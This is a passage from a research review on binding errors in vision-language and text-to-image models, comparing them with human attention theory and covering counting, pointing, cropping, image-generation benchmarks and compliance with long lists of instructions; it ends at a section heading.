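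Gemini-3.5-Flash and Qwen3-VL-Plus fit neither description on rows of three to six objects, where they made no more transfers than when the target appeared alone. In much denser scenes, marking the target produced the largest average gain, although marking doesn't enlarge the target or make the model take the objects one at a time. Enlarging an object doesn't help a model that has picked out the wrong one.

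## Whether handling entities one at a time removes the errors

If Treisman and Gelade's theory carries over to models, a model should make fewer binding errors when it handles objects one at a time. Haputhanthri and colleagues tested this with models that point, which means they write the coordinates of each relevant object in turn before answering a question about a picture. Earlier work had shown that pointing improves accuracy, but not whether a model that writes about one object at a time also attends to one object at a time.

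### Attention that moves from object to object

Haputhanthri and colleagues began with Molmo-7B, an open model trained to point. As Molmo counted objects in photographs, its attention settled on one object while it wrote that object's coordinates, then moved to the next. Its training rewarded correct coordinates but did not directly shape its attention. The centre of attention matched the written coordinates most closely in layer 19.

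To test whether attention determined the coordinates, the researchers replaced the attention map for one point with the map for another. This also had its largest effect in layer 19, where they found "search heads", attention heads that influence which object the model points to. The table shows the results for a picture in which Molmo would normally count eight objects in order.

| Change to the attention map | Objects Molmo points to |
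|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| At the second point, use the map for object 5 | 1, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| At the fifth point, use the map for object 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| Exchange the maps for objects 2 and 5 | 1, 5, 6, 7, 2, 8 |

Molmo seems to record the furthest object it has reached and resume from there, even after going back to an earlier one. Qwen2.5-VL has search heads too. Disabling a few greatly reduced its accuracy, while disabling random heads had little effect.

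### Training a model to point first

Haputhanthri and colleagues then fine-tuned one version of Qwen2.5-VL to answer directly and another to write each object's coordinates, colour and shape before answering.

In the search task, each picture held 50 coloured letters. The training pictures contained either one target, such as a blue H, or none, and the test pictures contained up to 50 copies of the target. Both versions were almost always right when there was one target. With more targets, only the pointing version remained accurate, although extra targets should make the search easier. The direct version had evidently learned some pattern in the training pictures rather than how to search.

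Extra targets also shorten the pointing version's search, because it stops at the first target it finds. With one target placed at random among 50 letters, it describes about 25 letters on average, compared with fewer than five when ten of the letters are targets. The test therefore doesn't show that the model can sustain a longer search than it was trained on.

Counting is a better test of that. Both versions were trained on pictures of up to 10 objects and then had to count 11 to 15. The pointing version still did well, but the direct version's accuracy fell to 0% on the larger counts. Gemma 3 and LLaVA-1.5 showed similar trends.

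Haputhanthri and colleagues conclude that pointing eliminates binding errors, but they measured accuracy rather than how often the models paired features wrongly, and counting is a weak test of binding. The direct version may have scored 0% partly because it never answered with a number above ten.

Their comparison of answer formats is more relevant to binding. The model did best when it wrote an object's coordinates immediately before describing it, and worse when it wrote the description first or wrote dots in place of the coordinates. Choosing a location therefore seems to help the model collect the features found there, much as attending to a location does in Treisman and Gelade's theory.

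The method needs a correct pointing trace for every training example, which is easy to produce for computer-generated shapes but not for most tasks. In real photographs, both versions counted poorly even within the trained range of 1 to 10, despite more than 21,000 training examples. The pointing version still generalised better to larger counts.

### Finding the objects and adding them up

Alghisi, Rizzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Getting to the Point*, separated two steps of counting, finding the objects and adding them up. They fine-tuned four models on pictures of one to nine shapes and tested them on pictures of 10 to 18. In the last column of the table, a program counts the points the model writes, so the model doesn't have to give a total.

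| Model | Direct, no fine-tuning | Pointing, no fine-tuning | Direct, fine-tuned | Pointing, fine-tuned | Pointing, fine-tuned, program counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 21% | 3% | 31% | 19% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 23% | 14% | 32% | 46% | 95% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 19% | 9% | 30% | 72% | 92% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 47% | 24% | 46% | 97% | 98% |

Direct answers did not fall to 0% here, possibly because Alghisi and colleagues used a lighter form of fine-tuning, which may have preserved more of the models' original abilities.

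The smaller Qwen model wrote the right number of points 80% of the time but gave the right total only 19% of the time, so many of its mistakes came after it had found the objects. Without fine-tuning, pointing made all four models worse, so asking a model to take objects one at a time is not enough if it can't point accurately.

Larger models don't reliably benefit either. In *Give the Model a Finger*, Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) let nine models place numbered tags on a picture and look at the tagged picture before answering. The table shows six of the nine models.

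| Model | Up to 60 dots, direct | Photos of 8–80 objects, direct | Photos of 2–10 objects, direct | The same, step by step | The same, with tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 52% | 89% | 89% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 51% | 92% | 92% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72% | 24% | 74% | 77% | 82% |
| Grok 4.5 | 54% | 14% | 59% | 77% | 68% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48% | 25% | 66% | 76% | 79% |
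| GPT-5 mini | 48% | 12% | 67% | 66% | 66% |

In the photographs of 2 to 10 objects, only Qwen3-VL-32B gained more from tags than chance could easily explain. Tags didn't reliably help any model with the crowded photographs. Models that placed tags imprecisely tended to lose accuracy on the dots.

The models that pointed precisely did use their tags. When Jia and colleagues secretly removed a correct tag, Gemini 3.7 Flash replaced it 84% of the time. In crowded photographs, these models mostly erred by skipping objects and rarely by counting one twice, so their errors are weak evidence about binding.

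### Lines drawn across the picture

Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning*, tried to encourage serial processing without training the model. They drew three horizontal lines across each picture, numbered the four strips, and told the model to scan the strips in order. With flat coloured shapes, GPT-4o's search score rose from 0.48 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its counting accuracy rose from 12% to 39%. Its accuracy at counting objects in photographs rose only from 30% to 36%. Telling the model to think step by step, without the lines, helped less.

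The lines seem to help for more than one reason. Removing the strip numbers reduced GPT-4o's counting accuracy from 32% to 19%, close to the 17% it scored without lines, but hardly changed its search score. The numbers may help the model track its position while counting, whereas search seems to benefit from almost any division of the picture.

The lines helped least when the models had to describe every object in a scene, the task that depends most directly on binding. For flat scenes, the lines reduced the average number of corrections GPT-4o's descriptions needed from 1.94 to 1.62. For three-dimensional scenes, the number rose slightly, from 7.91 to 7.98. Llama 4's descriptions got worse in both kinds of scene. Dividing the picture into a grid helped GPT-4o search but made its descriptions worse than they were without lines, perhaps because the grid cut the scene into too many pieces.

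### Written reasoning

Written reasoning makes a model answer in steps, but the steps need not correspond to objects. *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026) found that step-by-step prompting raised GPT-4o's average score on visual puzzles by only 1.1 points and helped little or not at all with counting patterns. Increasing GPT-5 mini's reasoning budget brought diminishing returns.

Gemini 3.7 Flash's written counts show why it matters what a model does at each step. Jia and colleagues examined 30 of its step-by-step answers for pictures of 80 or more dots. The model tallied the dots row by row in six answers, all of which were right. In the other 24, it estimated the number in each region and added the estimates, and only eight were right. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since regularly spaced dots may have been easier to count and more likely to prompt a row-by-row tally.

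Models can also reason before a "direct" answer without showing it. Gemini 3.7 Flash used a median of 480 hidden reasoning tokens per direct answer, and 3,146 for pictures of 150 dots, so its success with large numbers of dots is not evidence that it can count them all at once. When Jia and colleagues turned off GPT-5 mini's reasoning, the largest number of dots it could count with at least 80% accuracy fell from seven to two.

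Wick used the number of reasoning tokens as a rough counterpart to human search time. When GPT-5.5 searched for a red T, each extra letter added about 5.0 reasoning tokens if the target was present and 2.9 if it was absent. People show the opposite pattern, with each extra letter adding more time when the target is absent. The model came closer to the human pattern when it searched for a T among Ls and all the letters were black. Each extra letter then added 3.8 tokens if the target was present and 12.5 if it was absent.

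Claude Opus 4.8 was just as accurate as GPT-5.5 in the search for the red T, but used a median of about five tokens, too few to describe 32 letters. Either the model can check many letters in parallel, or its layers carry out a search without writing it out. Written steps are therefore not necessary for this kind of search, though they help some models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 90% on 32 letters without extended reasoning and 98% with it.

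### What current models can and can't do

Two of the failures that Campbell and colleagues found in 2024 have disappeared in the strongest models, at least on simple displays. Those models find a target among distractors that share its features, and they count well beyond five objects. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept at least 80% accuracy up to about 150 dots, but Claude Sonnet 5 did so only up to 20 dots and Grok 4.5 only up to six.

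Objects in photographs remain much harder to count than dots. Even the two Gemini models miscounted about half of the photographs of 8 to 80 objects, and about 80% of those with more than 60.

Models also fail at tasks that require looking at a picture repeatedly. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) includes problems such as counting tangled loops, enclosed regions and matching silhouettes. GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% of the problems and Claude Fable 5 3.5%, while three people averaged 96.1%. The scores don't show how many of the mistakes involved binding, because tracing a loop is difficult even if every line has the same colour.

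Some remaining errors clearly have another cause. When Wick showed Claude Opus 4.8 only vertical bars and asked whether any bar was tilted, the model wrongly answered yes on 49 of 100 trials. These were feature errors, because the pictures contained no tilted object from which the model could have taken the tilt.

It is less clear whether models have improved as much at describing many objects. Experiments by Campbell and colleagues and by Izadi and colleagues tested such descriptions directly, but on models that have since been replaced. Success at search doesn't settle this, because a model can find a target by recognising one combination, without correctly pairing the features of every object as a full description requires.

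### Cropping and enlarging

A model that crops a picture can examine one region at a time and receive a new encoding of it. In *VisualNeedle*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 300 questions about tiny details in crowded scenes, such as the colour of one person's clothes. Cropping raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 16% to 56%, close to the 63% that people achieved by majority vote. GPT-5.4 improved from 14% to 31%, although it made about 11 crops per question while Gemini made fewer than four, so where a model looks seems to matter more than how often it looks. Tests that replaced the crops with black images confirmed that success depended on what the crops showed.

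Cropping removes other objects, adds detail and makes the model encode the region again. Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, separated these effects. They collected questions that three models got wrong at first but right after a zoom into the correct region, then tested more limited ways of looking again. The table covers two sets of questions, mainly about objects, whose pictures the models had received at reduced resolution. Figures in brackets show how often the same change to a random region corrected the answer.

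| Second look | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the region's stored vectors after the full picture | 4% (1%) | 9% (4%) | 8% (1%) |
| Keep only the region's stored vectors | 13% (7%) | 21% (14%) | 25% (14%) |
| Mask everything outside the region and encode again | 23% (9%) | 38% (15%) | 32% (15%) |
| Encode the region again at the same size | 20% (2%) | 27% (4%) | 21% (2%) |
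| Enlarge the same pixels and encode them again | 67% (1%) | 65% (2%) | 74% (2%) |

Enlarging the region adds no visual detail, but it spreads the region over more patches. Enlargement corrected about two thirds or more of the errors, while removing the surroundings without enlarging the region helped much less. For these questions, encoding the region more finely mattered more than removing competing objects.

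The result may not apply to large, clear objects, because the simpler kinds of second look became more effective as the first view approached full resolution. Ge and colleagues also supplied the correct region. When the models guessed the region from heavily reduced pictures, their guesses covered the target for only 19% to 62% of questions.

A model can get some of the benefit of zooming without taking a second look when it answers. *Zooming without Zooming* (2026) used zoomed-in regions to create training examples, then taught a model to answer from the whole picture in a single pass. The model became better at fine details. As with Claude's quick searches, a model can sometimes learn to do in one pass what another does in several.

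### How closely this resembles human attention

Human attention seems to filter out competing objects while they are still in view. People can also move their eyes to see an object in more detail. Cropping resembles an eye movement because it gives the model a new encoding.

Pointing and written reasoning don't make most current models encode the picture again. The picture comes before the question, so its vectors can't depend on what the user asks. When the model later writes "the second car is blue", it uses those same vectors. If they no longer record which colour belongs to which car, going through the cars one at a time can't restore that information.

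Pointing works well with simple shapes, which suggests that the first encoding usually preserves which features belong to which shape. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* supports this. It left an image encoder unchanged and compared ways of reading the colour and shape of one object in a crowded picture. A probe succeeded only if it answered correctly both before and after the target swapped features with another object. Probes that used one vector for the whole picture succeeded at most 3.5% of the time. A probe that learned which patches to select succeeded 93.5% of the time, and one that was given the target's location succeeded 99.3% of the time.

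Results were worse on photographs. When the task was to identify the colours of two objects of the same kind, such as two animals, the probe got both right only 17% of the time. Even when given the target's location, it succeeded 33% of the time. Some information about which colour belonged to which object may have been lost, but ambiguous colours or a weak probe could also explain the low accuracy.

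### Lost assignments and failed look-ups

Researchers disagree about how often the correct information is still available when a model answers wrongly. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, tested LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL on the colours, materials and shapes of objects in photographs. They used probes on the vectors covering each object and estimated that the correct information was present in 84% of LLaVA's errors and 70% of Qwen's. Increasing the model's attention to the object corrected errors twice as often when the probe had found the information as when it hadn't.

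This seems to contradict Ge and colleagues, who corrected few errors by reusing stored vectors, but the two groups studied different errors. Ge and colleagues studied errors that zooming in could fix, often about small details in shrunken pictures, while Veikherman and colleagues studied a wider range of errors about object attributes. The probes may also have detected information in a form the models couldn't use.

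Such probes are hard to interpret, as experiments that copy internal states from one run of a model to another show. *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) found correct answers in the middle layers of three models that had answered wrongly, but copying the states at those layers did not reliably change the output. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) found that copying only the last token's state also failed, but copying the states of the whole sequence succeeded. Finding a readable answer therefore does not prove that the look-up failed, and the information may still be present even when copying a state does not change the output.

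A better test would start with pictures for which the model gives a neighbouring object's colour. Researchers would remove every stored image vector except those covering the target, then ask for the target's colour again. If the model now answered correctly, the first encoding had preserved the link between the target and its colour, and the look-up had failed. If it still named the neighbour's colour, researchers would encode the target's pixels again without the neighbour, keeping the size the same so that extra detail could not explain an improvement. A correct answer then would mean that the first encoding had probably lost the link.

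Ge and colleagues ran both steps, but on wrong answers of every kind, so their figures don't show how binding errors alone would divide. In Assouel and colleagues' experiments, however, correcting a model's position ID repaired some errors without re-encoding the picture, so at least some of those assignments had survived. Pointing could correct errors where the assignment survived, but a lost assignment would require another look at the picture.

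## Image prompts that describe several objects

A vision-language model has to identify which properties in a picture belong to the same object. A text-to-image model gets that information from the prompt and has to preserve it while generating the objects and their positions. The human experiments tested perception and memory, so their predictions apply to image generation only by analogy.

### How a colour reaches the wrong object

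Given the prompt "a white violin and a red bicycle", Show-o2, a model that both interprets and generates images, merged the two objects into one (Park and Han, 2026, *Structural Self-Teaching for Compositional Generation in Unified Multimodal Models*). A model can get the colours in this prompt wrong at several stages.

When a text encoder processes "a white violin and a red bicycle", the vector for "bicycle" should pick up "red", but it may also pick up some of "white". In encoders that process text from left to right, such as CLIP's, "white" can affect the vector for "bicycle", but "red" can't affect the vector for "violin". At this stage, the second object is therefore more likely than the first to pick up the wrong colour. CLIP's training also did little to reward keeping the two colours apart.

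When the image generator starts, no region is yet a violin or a bicycle, and the areas that respond to the two nouns can overlap. If a patch that will become part of the bicycle puts a weight of 0.5 on "red" and 0.2 on "white", it receives some of both colours. Each later step builds on the previous result, so if the patch begins to turn white, the model may treat it as part of a white object and make it whiter.

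In older diffusion models, the words' vectors stay fixed while the model uses them to generate the image. Many newer generators, called diffusion transformers, process words and image patches together, so the words' vectors also change as the image forms. These changes could help the model correct an early mistake, or they could spread the mistake further.

If the prompt describes only the violin as white, a white bicycle would be a binding error. A brown violin would be a feature error, probably because violins are usually brown. An object that merges the violin and the bicycle doesn't fit clearly into either category.

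A model that fails in this way may still be able to recognise what the prompt describes. Park and Han showed several models of this kind pictures that matched long prompts and asked about each detail. Accuracy fell only slightly as the prompts got longer, whereas the models' scores for generating such pictures fell almost to zero. Park and Han point out that the two scores aren't directly comparable, because answering questions about a picture is a different task from making one.

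### Tests that models have outgrown

GenEval, introduced in 2023, was for years a standard test of whether generated images match their prompts. It has 553 short prompts in six categories, one of which asks for two objects in different colours. An object detector identifies the objects in each image, and CLIP classifies their colours. Hu, Bell and Zheng note in *GenOlympiad* (2026) that scores have risen from 0.61 to about 0.90.

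The true success rate is probably higher than GenEval's automatic score. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, had people judge images from eight models. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image succeeded 96.7% of the time when a language model had expanded the prompts, but its automatic score was only 82.1%. The detector, trained on ordinary photographs, mistook a toothbrush above a bus for a bird. *EPIC* (2026) also found cases, including some with two coloured objects, in which the scorer rejected images that GPT-5.5 judged correct. GenEval is therefore saturated, and small differences between leading models' scores are weak evidence about binding.

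*FiRe* (2026) describes GenEval++ as a harder version of GenEval, with more demanding combinations of properties. T2I-CompBench++ has separate categories for binding colours, shapes and textures, and *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026) used its 2,394 validation prompts. ConceptMix (2024) makes prompts harder by adding concepts. A failed colour check in one of these tests could be a binding error, a feature error or an omission.

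GenEval 2 comes closer to separating these outcomes. Its 800 prompts each contain 3 to 10 "atoms", where an atom is an object, property, number or relation. The prompt "Seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants" has ten. Kamath and colleagues had people check every atom in half of the benchmark's images.

| Model | Objects | Attributes | Counts | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
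| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 55.1% | 30.4% | 22.3% | 11.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 91.6% | 70.3% | 52.2% | 39.5% |
| Qwen-Image | 99.1% | 85.6% | 70.3% | 60.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 99.0% | 91.4% | 70.1% | 70.2% |

Stable Diffusion 2.1 left out 45% of the objects, which could account for about two thirds of its attribute errors. Gemini left out only 1%, so omissions explain few of its errors. Kamath and colleagues say that many of the attribute errors came from properties that ended up on the wrong object, but they don't say how many. The rest would be feature errors.

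### How success falls as prompts grow

A picture counts as correct only if every atom is right. The table shows how often two models produced a correct picture, with about 50 images at each length. The last column shows the rate expected if each atom independently had an 84.4% chance of being right, which is Gemini's average.

| Atoms | Qwen-Image | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | Expected for Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
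| 3 | 58% | 58% | 60% |
| 4 | 46% | 58% | 51% |
| 5 | 40% | 42% | 43% |
| 6 | 34% | 36% | 36% |
| 7 | 10% | 18% | 31% |
| 8 | 20% | 20% | 26% |
| 9 | 4% | 12% | 22% |
| 10 | 2% | 4% | 18% |

Gemini did about as well as the calculation predicts on prompts with up to six atoms. It did worse than predicted on longer prompts, possibly because their parts interfere with one another. Longer prompts may also contain a larger share of difficult atoms.

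The difficult atoms are mostly counts and relations. The flamingo prompt has three objects, three attributes, two counts, one position and one verb. At Gemini's average success rate for each kind of atom (86.7% for verbs), it would get the whole prompt right about 22% of the time. Perfect accuracy on objects and attributes would raise that only to 30%. Most of the decline in accuracy as prompts get longer therefore isn't evidence that colours or materials move between objects.

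Some of the counting errors could be binding errors. If a prompt asks for four bicycles and three cows, a picture with three bicycles and four cows has swapped the numbers, while a picture with five bicycles has a number that isn't in the prompt. GenEval 2 scores both as wrong counts. To show that binding gets harder as prompts describe more objects, researchers would have to measure how often objects take on properties of other objects in the prompt, do this separately for each number of objects, and correct for guessing.

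More recent results use an automatic score. A vision-language model answers a question about each atom, and the score is the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the right answers:

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*)^(1/*n*)

One confident "no" brings the score close to zero, but an uncertain answer lowers it only slightly. If nine answers out of ten have a probability of 1 and the tenth has 0.5, the score is 0.93. The score is therefore not the same as the share of correct pictures. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 44.6 out of 100 on the automatic measure, but human judges found that it got only 31% of prompts fully right. *Look Back to Move Forward* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 63.4 for that model's successor, Nano Banana 2, which gets 95.1% of attributes right but only 76.4% of counts.

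### Faces and clothes that move between people

MultiBind, the benchmark that Tian and colleagues built from photographs of two to four people, gives the best evidence about which errors are binding errors. For each of its 508 scenes, a model receives a background, a prompt that averages 474 words, and a reference photo of each person in a standard pose and expression. The model has to keep each person's face and appearance, and take the new pose and expression from the prompt.

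The first figure in each cell below is the share of generated people who came to resemble someone else in the scene. The second is the share who drifted, meaning they lost their own likeness without coming to resemble anyone else in the scene.

| Model | Face | Appearance | Pose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 13.1% / 2.8% | 3.4% / 1.2% | 1.2% / 30.8% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 12.8% / 4.9% | 4.7% / 0.8% | 1.9% / 37.5% |
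| Seedream 4.5 | 36.1% / 5.3% | 5.7% / 2.5% | 2.5% / 36.8% |
| HunyuanImage-3.0 | 15.6% / 45.6% | 16.2% / 5.8% | 2.5% / 38.4% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 36.2% / 20.1% | 37.5% / 14.1% | 5.5% / 54.1% |
| OmniGen2 | 30.7% / 27.5% | 34.5% / 8.0% | 7.9% / 39.3% |

The human evidence predicts that when a model fails to give a feature to the right person, the feature should still appear in the image. This holds for appearance, including clothes, in all six models, and for faces in all but HunyuanImage-3.0. It also holds for expressions, with drift (loss of the requested feature) of at most 2.1%. It does not hold for poses, which the models mostly lost instead of giving to someone else. Tian and colleagues suggest that the prompt only partly specifies pose and that the measure is sensitive to distance and cropping, so some of this drift may not be model error.

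Seedream 4.5 usually preserved a person's own face but mixed in someone else's. In 53.7% of its images, at least one face resembled two or more of the originals. The interference view would predict such blends. Qwen-Image-Edit and OmniGen2 more often swapped faces or clothes outright, which looks more like retrieving the wrong person's photo.

However, the benchmark usually matches generated people to the originals by their order from left to right. If a model draws two people perfectly but in each other's places, the benchmark counts both their faces and their clothes as swapped. That may have happened often with OmniGen2, which swapped faces in 18.2% of images and appearance in 18.9%. It would still be a binding error, since each person is in the wrong place, but each would be wearing the right clothes.

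Tian and colleagues don't report results separately for two, three and four people, so MultiBind can't yet show whether these errors increase with the number of people.

### From adjusting attention to revising the picture

Early remedies changed a model's attention while it was generating an image. Attend-and-Excite, from 2023, found the requested object receiving the least attention and adjusted the unfinished image to increase that attention. This mainly addressed omissions. SynGen, from the same year, used the prompt's grammar to determine which words' attention maps should overlap. In the violin example, it would make the map for "red" overlap more with the map for "bicycle" and less with the one for "violin". Both methods left the trained model unchanged, so they had to repeat their adjustments for every image.

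Park and Han moved the correction into training. Their method uses a model's ability to interpret images to find the part of a training picture that each phrase describes. It then trains the image generator to make each region match the corresponding region of that picture and differ from the regions for other phrases. In one comparison using BLIP-3o, a small open model, this raised accuracy on objects from 76.2% to 81.4% and on counts from 31.4% to 37.3%, compared with ordinary training on the same pictures. The method was meant to stop properties from leaking between objects, but accuracy on attributes barely changed, from 53.6% to 54.3%.

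One experiment shows that the pairing of phrases and places matters. During training, the model received a rough map of where the content of each phrase belonged, but it was tested without the map. Its overall GenEval 2 score was 16.1 after training with correct maps, 15.5 after training without maps, and 14.7 after training with maps that assigned phrases to the wrong regions. The maps worked best in the earliest layer, perhaps because the model determines the layout early in each pass. The differences are small and come from single training runs, and they don't show where binding errors arise in an unmodified model.

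By late 2026, the highest scores came from systems that rewrite the prompt or revise the picture. Wang and colleagues trained a planner, a vision-language model that checks each picture and decides whether to edit it, start again or stop. It can create up to five pictures per prompt and averaged 2.6. The table shows automatic GenEval 2 scores for the image generator Qwen-Image-2512.

| Method | Objects | Attributes | Counts | Positions | Overall |
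|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 97.9 | 65.2 | 66.9 | 58.1 | 29.0 |
| Rewritten prompt | 97.3 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 73.8 | 39.8 |
| Revision, untrained planner | 97.9 | 88.9 | 72.4 | 64.4 | 49.7 |
| Revision, trained planner | 99.4 | 97.2 | 90.3 | 92.5 | 84.3 |

Rewriting raised the attribute score by 16 points, although the model was already drawing nearly all the objects. Rewritten prompts typically describe each object in its own sentence or two. In an example from Kamath and colleagues, "a green bus and a purple microwave" becomes several sentences about the bus followed by several about the microwave. This separates the objects in the text, which may reduce mixing in the encoder. It also repeats and elaborates on their properties, so separation may not explain the whole gain.

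Revision is closer to handling entities one at a time, because each edit can target particular mistakes. The gains support the prediction that serial processing reduces binding errors, but the scores exaggerate the gains. The planner revised images using feedback from the same kind of score that determined the final result, and the system submitted the highest-scoring picture. Wang and colleagues also trained the planner on prompts made for GenEval 2. The improvement isn't limited to that benchmark, though, since the system scored 89.3 on GenEval++, compared with 77.5 for the best generator working alone.

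Editing can also introduce errors. Unlike a person, who can attend to one object without changing the others, an image editor may redraw the whole scene, so a request to recolour one object can alter another that was already right. Wang and colleagues therefore let the planner return to any earlier picture. On 200 prompts that remained unsolved after three pictures, the average final score was 55.2 when the planner could choose any picture to edit, 52.4 when it had to use the best one so far, and 50.2 when it had to use the latest.

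Planning can also help for reasons unrelated to binding. GenOlympiad tests 801 very hard prompts, such as one for 23 dice that add up to 131. When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5, the share of fully correct pictures rose from 14.9% to 33.0%. The largest gain was on prompts that require calculation, where the language model could work out the answer in advance. But the share fell from 18.4% to 12.5% on spatial prompts.

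GPT-6 Astra did better still, with 40.5%, by writing a program that drew the picture. A program can specify each object's colour and position separately, so there are no attention maps in which colours could mix. Hu and colleagues found its pictures less attractive than those from image generators, and their benchmark doesn't measure how much of its advantage comes from better binding.

### Similar, neighbouring and familiar objects

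The other predictions remain largely untested in image generation. The evidence on similarity comes mainly from Campbell and colleagues, who found that four older text-to-image models made more errors when the requested objects shared more features, though their error count included omissions. MultiBind could provide a better test because Tian and colleagues measured how alike the people in each original photograph were. They could check whether models swap two people's coats more often when the coats are similar.

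Objects can be close together in the prompt or in the picture, and either kind of closeness could affect binding errors. Xu and colleagues found that when vision-language models gave the colour or position of the wrong object in a photograph, that object was usually next to the target. MultiBind records which other person each generated person resembles, so researchers could calculate how often the two are neighbours in generated images. That figure would need the same correction for chance, since in a scene with two people the other person is always a neighbour.

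No published score directly compares familiar and unfamiliar combinations. GenEval 2 combines objects and properties at random, producing prompts such as "a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo", but Kamath and colleagues don't separate the results by how common each pairing is. High attribute scores show that current models can often draw unusual combinations, but they don't show whether familiar ones are easier.

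A good test would also have to distinguish habit from leakage. If the prompt asks for a yellow flamingo beside a pink sunflower, either could turn the flamingo pink. If it asks for a blue sunflower instead, a blue flamingo would suggest leakage and a pink one would suggest habit.

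## Lists of constraints and instructions

A request can assign constraints and actions to paragraphs, files or people, much as an image prompt assigns colours and positions to objects. The human findings about colours and shapes can apply to these requests only if a model could attach an instruction to the wrong entity, and in many long requests it can't. If a user asks for one essay in French with three paragraphs and no commas, every instruction belongs to the essay, so the model may ignore an instruction but can't attach it to the wrong entity. Most research on long lists of instructions uses requests of this kind.

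### How compliance falls

The longest lists come from IFScale, a 2025 benchmark in which models write a business report that must include between 10 and 500 specified words. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), a review of many such tests, reports that the best of 20 models included only 68% of the words on a 500-word list. On long lists, most errors were omissions.

As a list of instructions gets longer, models' success at following the whole list falls much faster than their success at following each instruction. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada et al., 2025) tested models with up to ten instructions about the form of a text, such as its length or its use of capital letters. GPT-4o followed 94% of single instructions and 85% of the instructions in lists of ten, but followed all ten in only 21% of its answers.

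Much of that collapse occurs because the probabilities multiply. If each of ten instructions independently has an 85% chance of success, all ten succeed 0.85¹⁰, or 20%, of the time. If the success rate for each instruction had stayed at 94%, the figure would have been 54%. The rest of the decline occurred because the success rate for each instruction fell as the list grew. The same group called the problem the "curse of instructions" in an earlier paper.

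In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) tested 15 newer models with 1 to 12 constraints at a time and checked every constraint with a program. Each added constraint reduced the average pass rate to about 92% of its previous level. GPT-5.5 satisfied the whole list at least half the time until there were seven constraints, and Claude Opus 4.7 until there were six. Twelve of the models fell below half at three constraints or fewer. Some failures occurred because models reached the output limit, since Claude Opus 4.7 rose from tenth place to second when Vasileva allowed longer outputs.

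Vasileva found that failures on different constraints were nearly independent. The average correlation between two constraints was 0.067, and the strongest correlations, about 0.5, were between constraints that depended on the same property, such as the number of sentences. With eight constraints, the models met 41% of the individual constraints and satisfied the whole list 5.7% of the time. Independence seems to predict less than 0.1% (0.41⁸), but that calculation assumes every model has the same pass rate, and the 41% averages strong and weak models. If one model met 80% of constraints and another met 2%, they would average 41%, but the first would complete 17% of its lists and the two together about 8%.

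Instructions can also interfere with each other. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) found in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* that tension between instructions explains an important part of the decline. In one of Harada and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines of code to 79 characters 97% of the time when that was the only rule, but 2% of the time when it had five other style rules. Rules about comments and variable names may have made the lines longer. Such a failure is not a binding error, because all six rules applied to the same program.

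Multimodal tests show a similar decline. MIA-Bench (2024) pairs 400 images with requests that combine several instructions, and another model scores how well each answer satisfies them. MMMT-IF (2024) spreads instructions about the form of the answers over a conversation about images that lasts up to 20 turns. Kutomanov reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed 100% of instructions when one was in force and 74% when six were, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 68% to 40%.

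Other tests use more realistic requests, in which the number of instructions is harder to separate from their difficulty. ComplexBench contains 1,150 requests, some with constraints that depend on one another, such as a step that applies only if a condition holds. *AGENTIF* (2025) takes its instructions from real agent applications, with an average of about 12 constraints each. The best model tested met every constraint in fewer than 30% of the instructions.

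### Order, repetition and competing work

An instruction's position in a list has no consistent effect on whether models follow it. In IFScale, models broke later instructions more often than earlier ones. This imbalance peaked at 150 to 200 instructions, then shrank as errors became more evenly spread across the list. In an experiment with up to 20 required words, GPT-4 favoured words early in the list and Llama 3 8B favoured later ones. In Vasileva's shorter lists, position made almost no difference.

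The effect of format is also hard to predict. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) varied the format of prompts containing 10 to 160 rules, and whether the rules appeared in the system prompt, which sets a model's general behaviour, or in the user's message. Placement mattered about as much as format, but the better placement differed between models. With 80 rules, all five models broke at least one rule in almost every answer, however the rules were presented.

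Repeating the instructions helps more reliably. In MMMT-IF, repeating all of them at the end of the input raised compliance by 22.3 percentage points on average. The instructions were already in the conversation, so part of the difficulty must have been finding them.

Models also follow instructions less reliably when they have another task to do. Kutomanov describes experiments by Mittal (2026) in which models had to follow instructions about the form of their answers while doing other work, from answering a question to solving a chain of arithmetic problems. Compliance fell by 2% to 21%, and by up to 50% for instructions that applied at the end of the answer, but it hardly fell for prohibitions. The instructions could also interfere with the other task, and one cut a model's accuracy on school maths problems from 93% to 27%. Repeating an instruction at the end of the prompt often restored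 compliance to between 90% and 100%.

This resembles the effect of the digit task in experiments on illusory conjunctions. But Mittal measured whether models complied, and a loss of compliance doesn't show that a model applied any instruction to the wrong entity.

### What a compliance score hides

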